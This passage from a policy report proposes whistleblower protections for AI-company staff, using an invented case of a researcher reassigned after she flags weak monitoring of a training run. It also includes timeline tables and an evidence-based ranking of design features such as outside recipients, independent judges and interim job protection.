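An outside auditor should check the figures, because Pentagon staff wrongly coded many cases as fully investigated. A company with few complaints could publish three-year totals to avoid identifying people. Publishing the figures does not fix a weak system by itself, and the military's rate has stayed low despite decades of reports to Congress. But GAO and POGO could hardly have found the Pentagon's problems without records to examine.

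### A model release three months away

In an invented case, Sato, a researcher at an AI company, reports on 1 March that her colleagues are barely monitoring a training run. On 15 March her manager moves her to another project, saying that the new project needs her more. The next day she complains that the move is a reprisal. The company plans to release the model on 1 June.

Cases like this are easy to miss. Compliance Week lists "an assignment quietly pulled" among the subtle forms that retaliation usually takes.

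The table compares the military's time limits with suggested deadlines for the proposed design. Allowing 45 days for a decision on reprisal is not unrealistic. NAVEX found that the median organisation closed its retaliation cases in 35 days, although a contested case with an outside judge would often take longer than a typical one.

| Date | Military-style process | Proposed design |
|---|---|---|
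| 4 March | | The recipient decides whether to ask for a short pause in training |
| 16 March | Sato complains of reprisal | Sato complains of reprisal |
| 18 March | | The company must have given its reasons in writing |
| 22 March | | Three engineers outside her chain of command answer her safety concern |
| 23 March | | The judge rules on interim protection |
| 30 April | | The judge decides whether reprisal occurred |
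| 15 May | Deadline for deciding whether to investigate fully | |
| 21 May | | The outside appeal ends |
| 1 June | Planned release | Planned release |
| 12 September | The 180-day limit passes | |
| 24 August of the next year | An investigation of average length (526 days) ends | |

Under the military-style process, even an investigator who met every deadline might have only just begun a full investigation when the model was released. The delay could be longer in practice. Government Executive reports that the services took an average of 17 to 84 days to tell the Defense Department's inspector general about a reprisal complaint, against a goal of ten. At 84 days, the office overseeing Sato's case would first hear of it on 8 June, a week after the release.

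Under the proposed design, the engineers answer Sato's concern ten weeks before the release. If they agree with her, the company has time to improve the monitoring and repeat some of the training. Their answer does not depend on whether she wins her reprisal case. If her manager can produce an email from February planning her move, the judge would probably rule for the company, but the company would still have to deal with the monitoring.

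If the judge thinks on 23 March that the move looks suspicious, Sato returns to the project while the case continues. If the company has a real security reason to keep her away, the judge could let another researcher use her questions to examine the monitoring records. Without either order, she might win on 30 April, after the training run has ended.

The timetable would be tight for a complicated case and would fail if Sato waited until May to complain. A company could also release the model early. The recipient should therefore have the power to refer an unresolved safety concern to the independent directors before any release.

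### Which features have the best support?

The ranking below reflects how well the records support each feature as a solution. "Direct" means results changed when someone applied the feature or something close to it. "Partial" means the evidence is indirect or mixed. "Reasoning alone" means no available record tests the solution, though the problem itself may be well documented.

| Rank | Feature | Main evidence | Support | Main cost |
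|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stated right to go outside, with a long list of recipients | Far fewer FBI complaints failed after Congress lengthened the list | Direct for the list, partial for going outside | Risk of leaks |
| 2 | Independent judge with outside appeal | An external panel reversed the first case it heard | Direct, but from very few cases | Fees and loss of control |
| 3 | Recipient outside the management line | 2.3 million aviation reports; mixed results at the Pentagon | Partial | A senior salary and some speed |
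| 4 | Anonymous two-way contact with logged access | Hotline data on anonymous reports; logs untested | Partial | Harder investigations |
| 5 | Burden on the employer | The Navy clearance case; similar overall rates under both tests | Partial | Harder to dismiss poor performers |
| 6 | Deadlines with consequences | Deadlines without consequences failed; hotlines are much faster | Partial | Rushed decisions or delayed releases |
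| 7 | Published counts with clear totals | Military records let auditors find problems | Partial | Risk of identifying people |
| 8 | Interim protection of job and shares | Remedies often come too late | Reasoning alone | About $101,000 for 66 days in the example |
| 9 | Protection for a reasonable belief about lawful risks | Many AI dangers break no law | Reasoning alone | More disputes over ordinary warnings |
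| 10 | Written reasons for dismissal | One disputed set of dismissals | Reasoning alone | Very little |

Low-ranked features can still be important. Interim protection might help Sato more than any other feature in the table, and a company that protected only reports of illegality might not protect her at all.

Cost should also affect what a company does first. Written reasons and access logs are cheap enough to justify by reasoning alone. Interim protection costs more, so a company might reasonably want evidence before making it permanent. It could offer the protection for two years and publish how many people asked for it, how many received it from a judge, and how many of those people were still in their jobs a year later.
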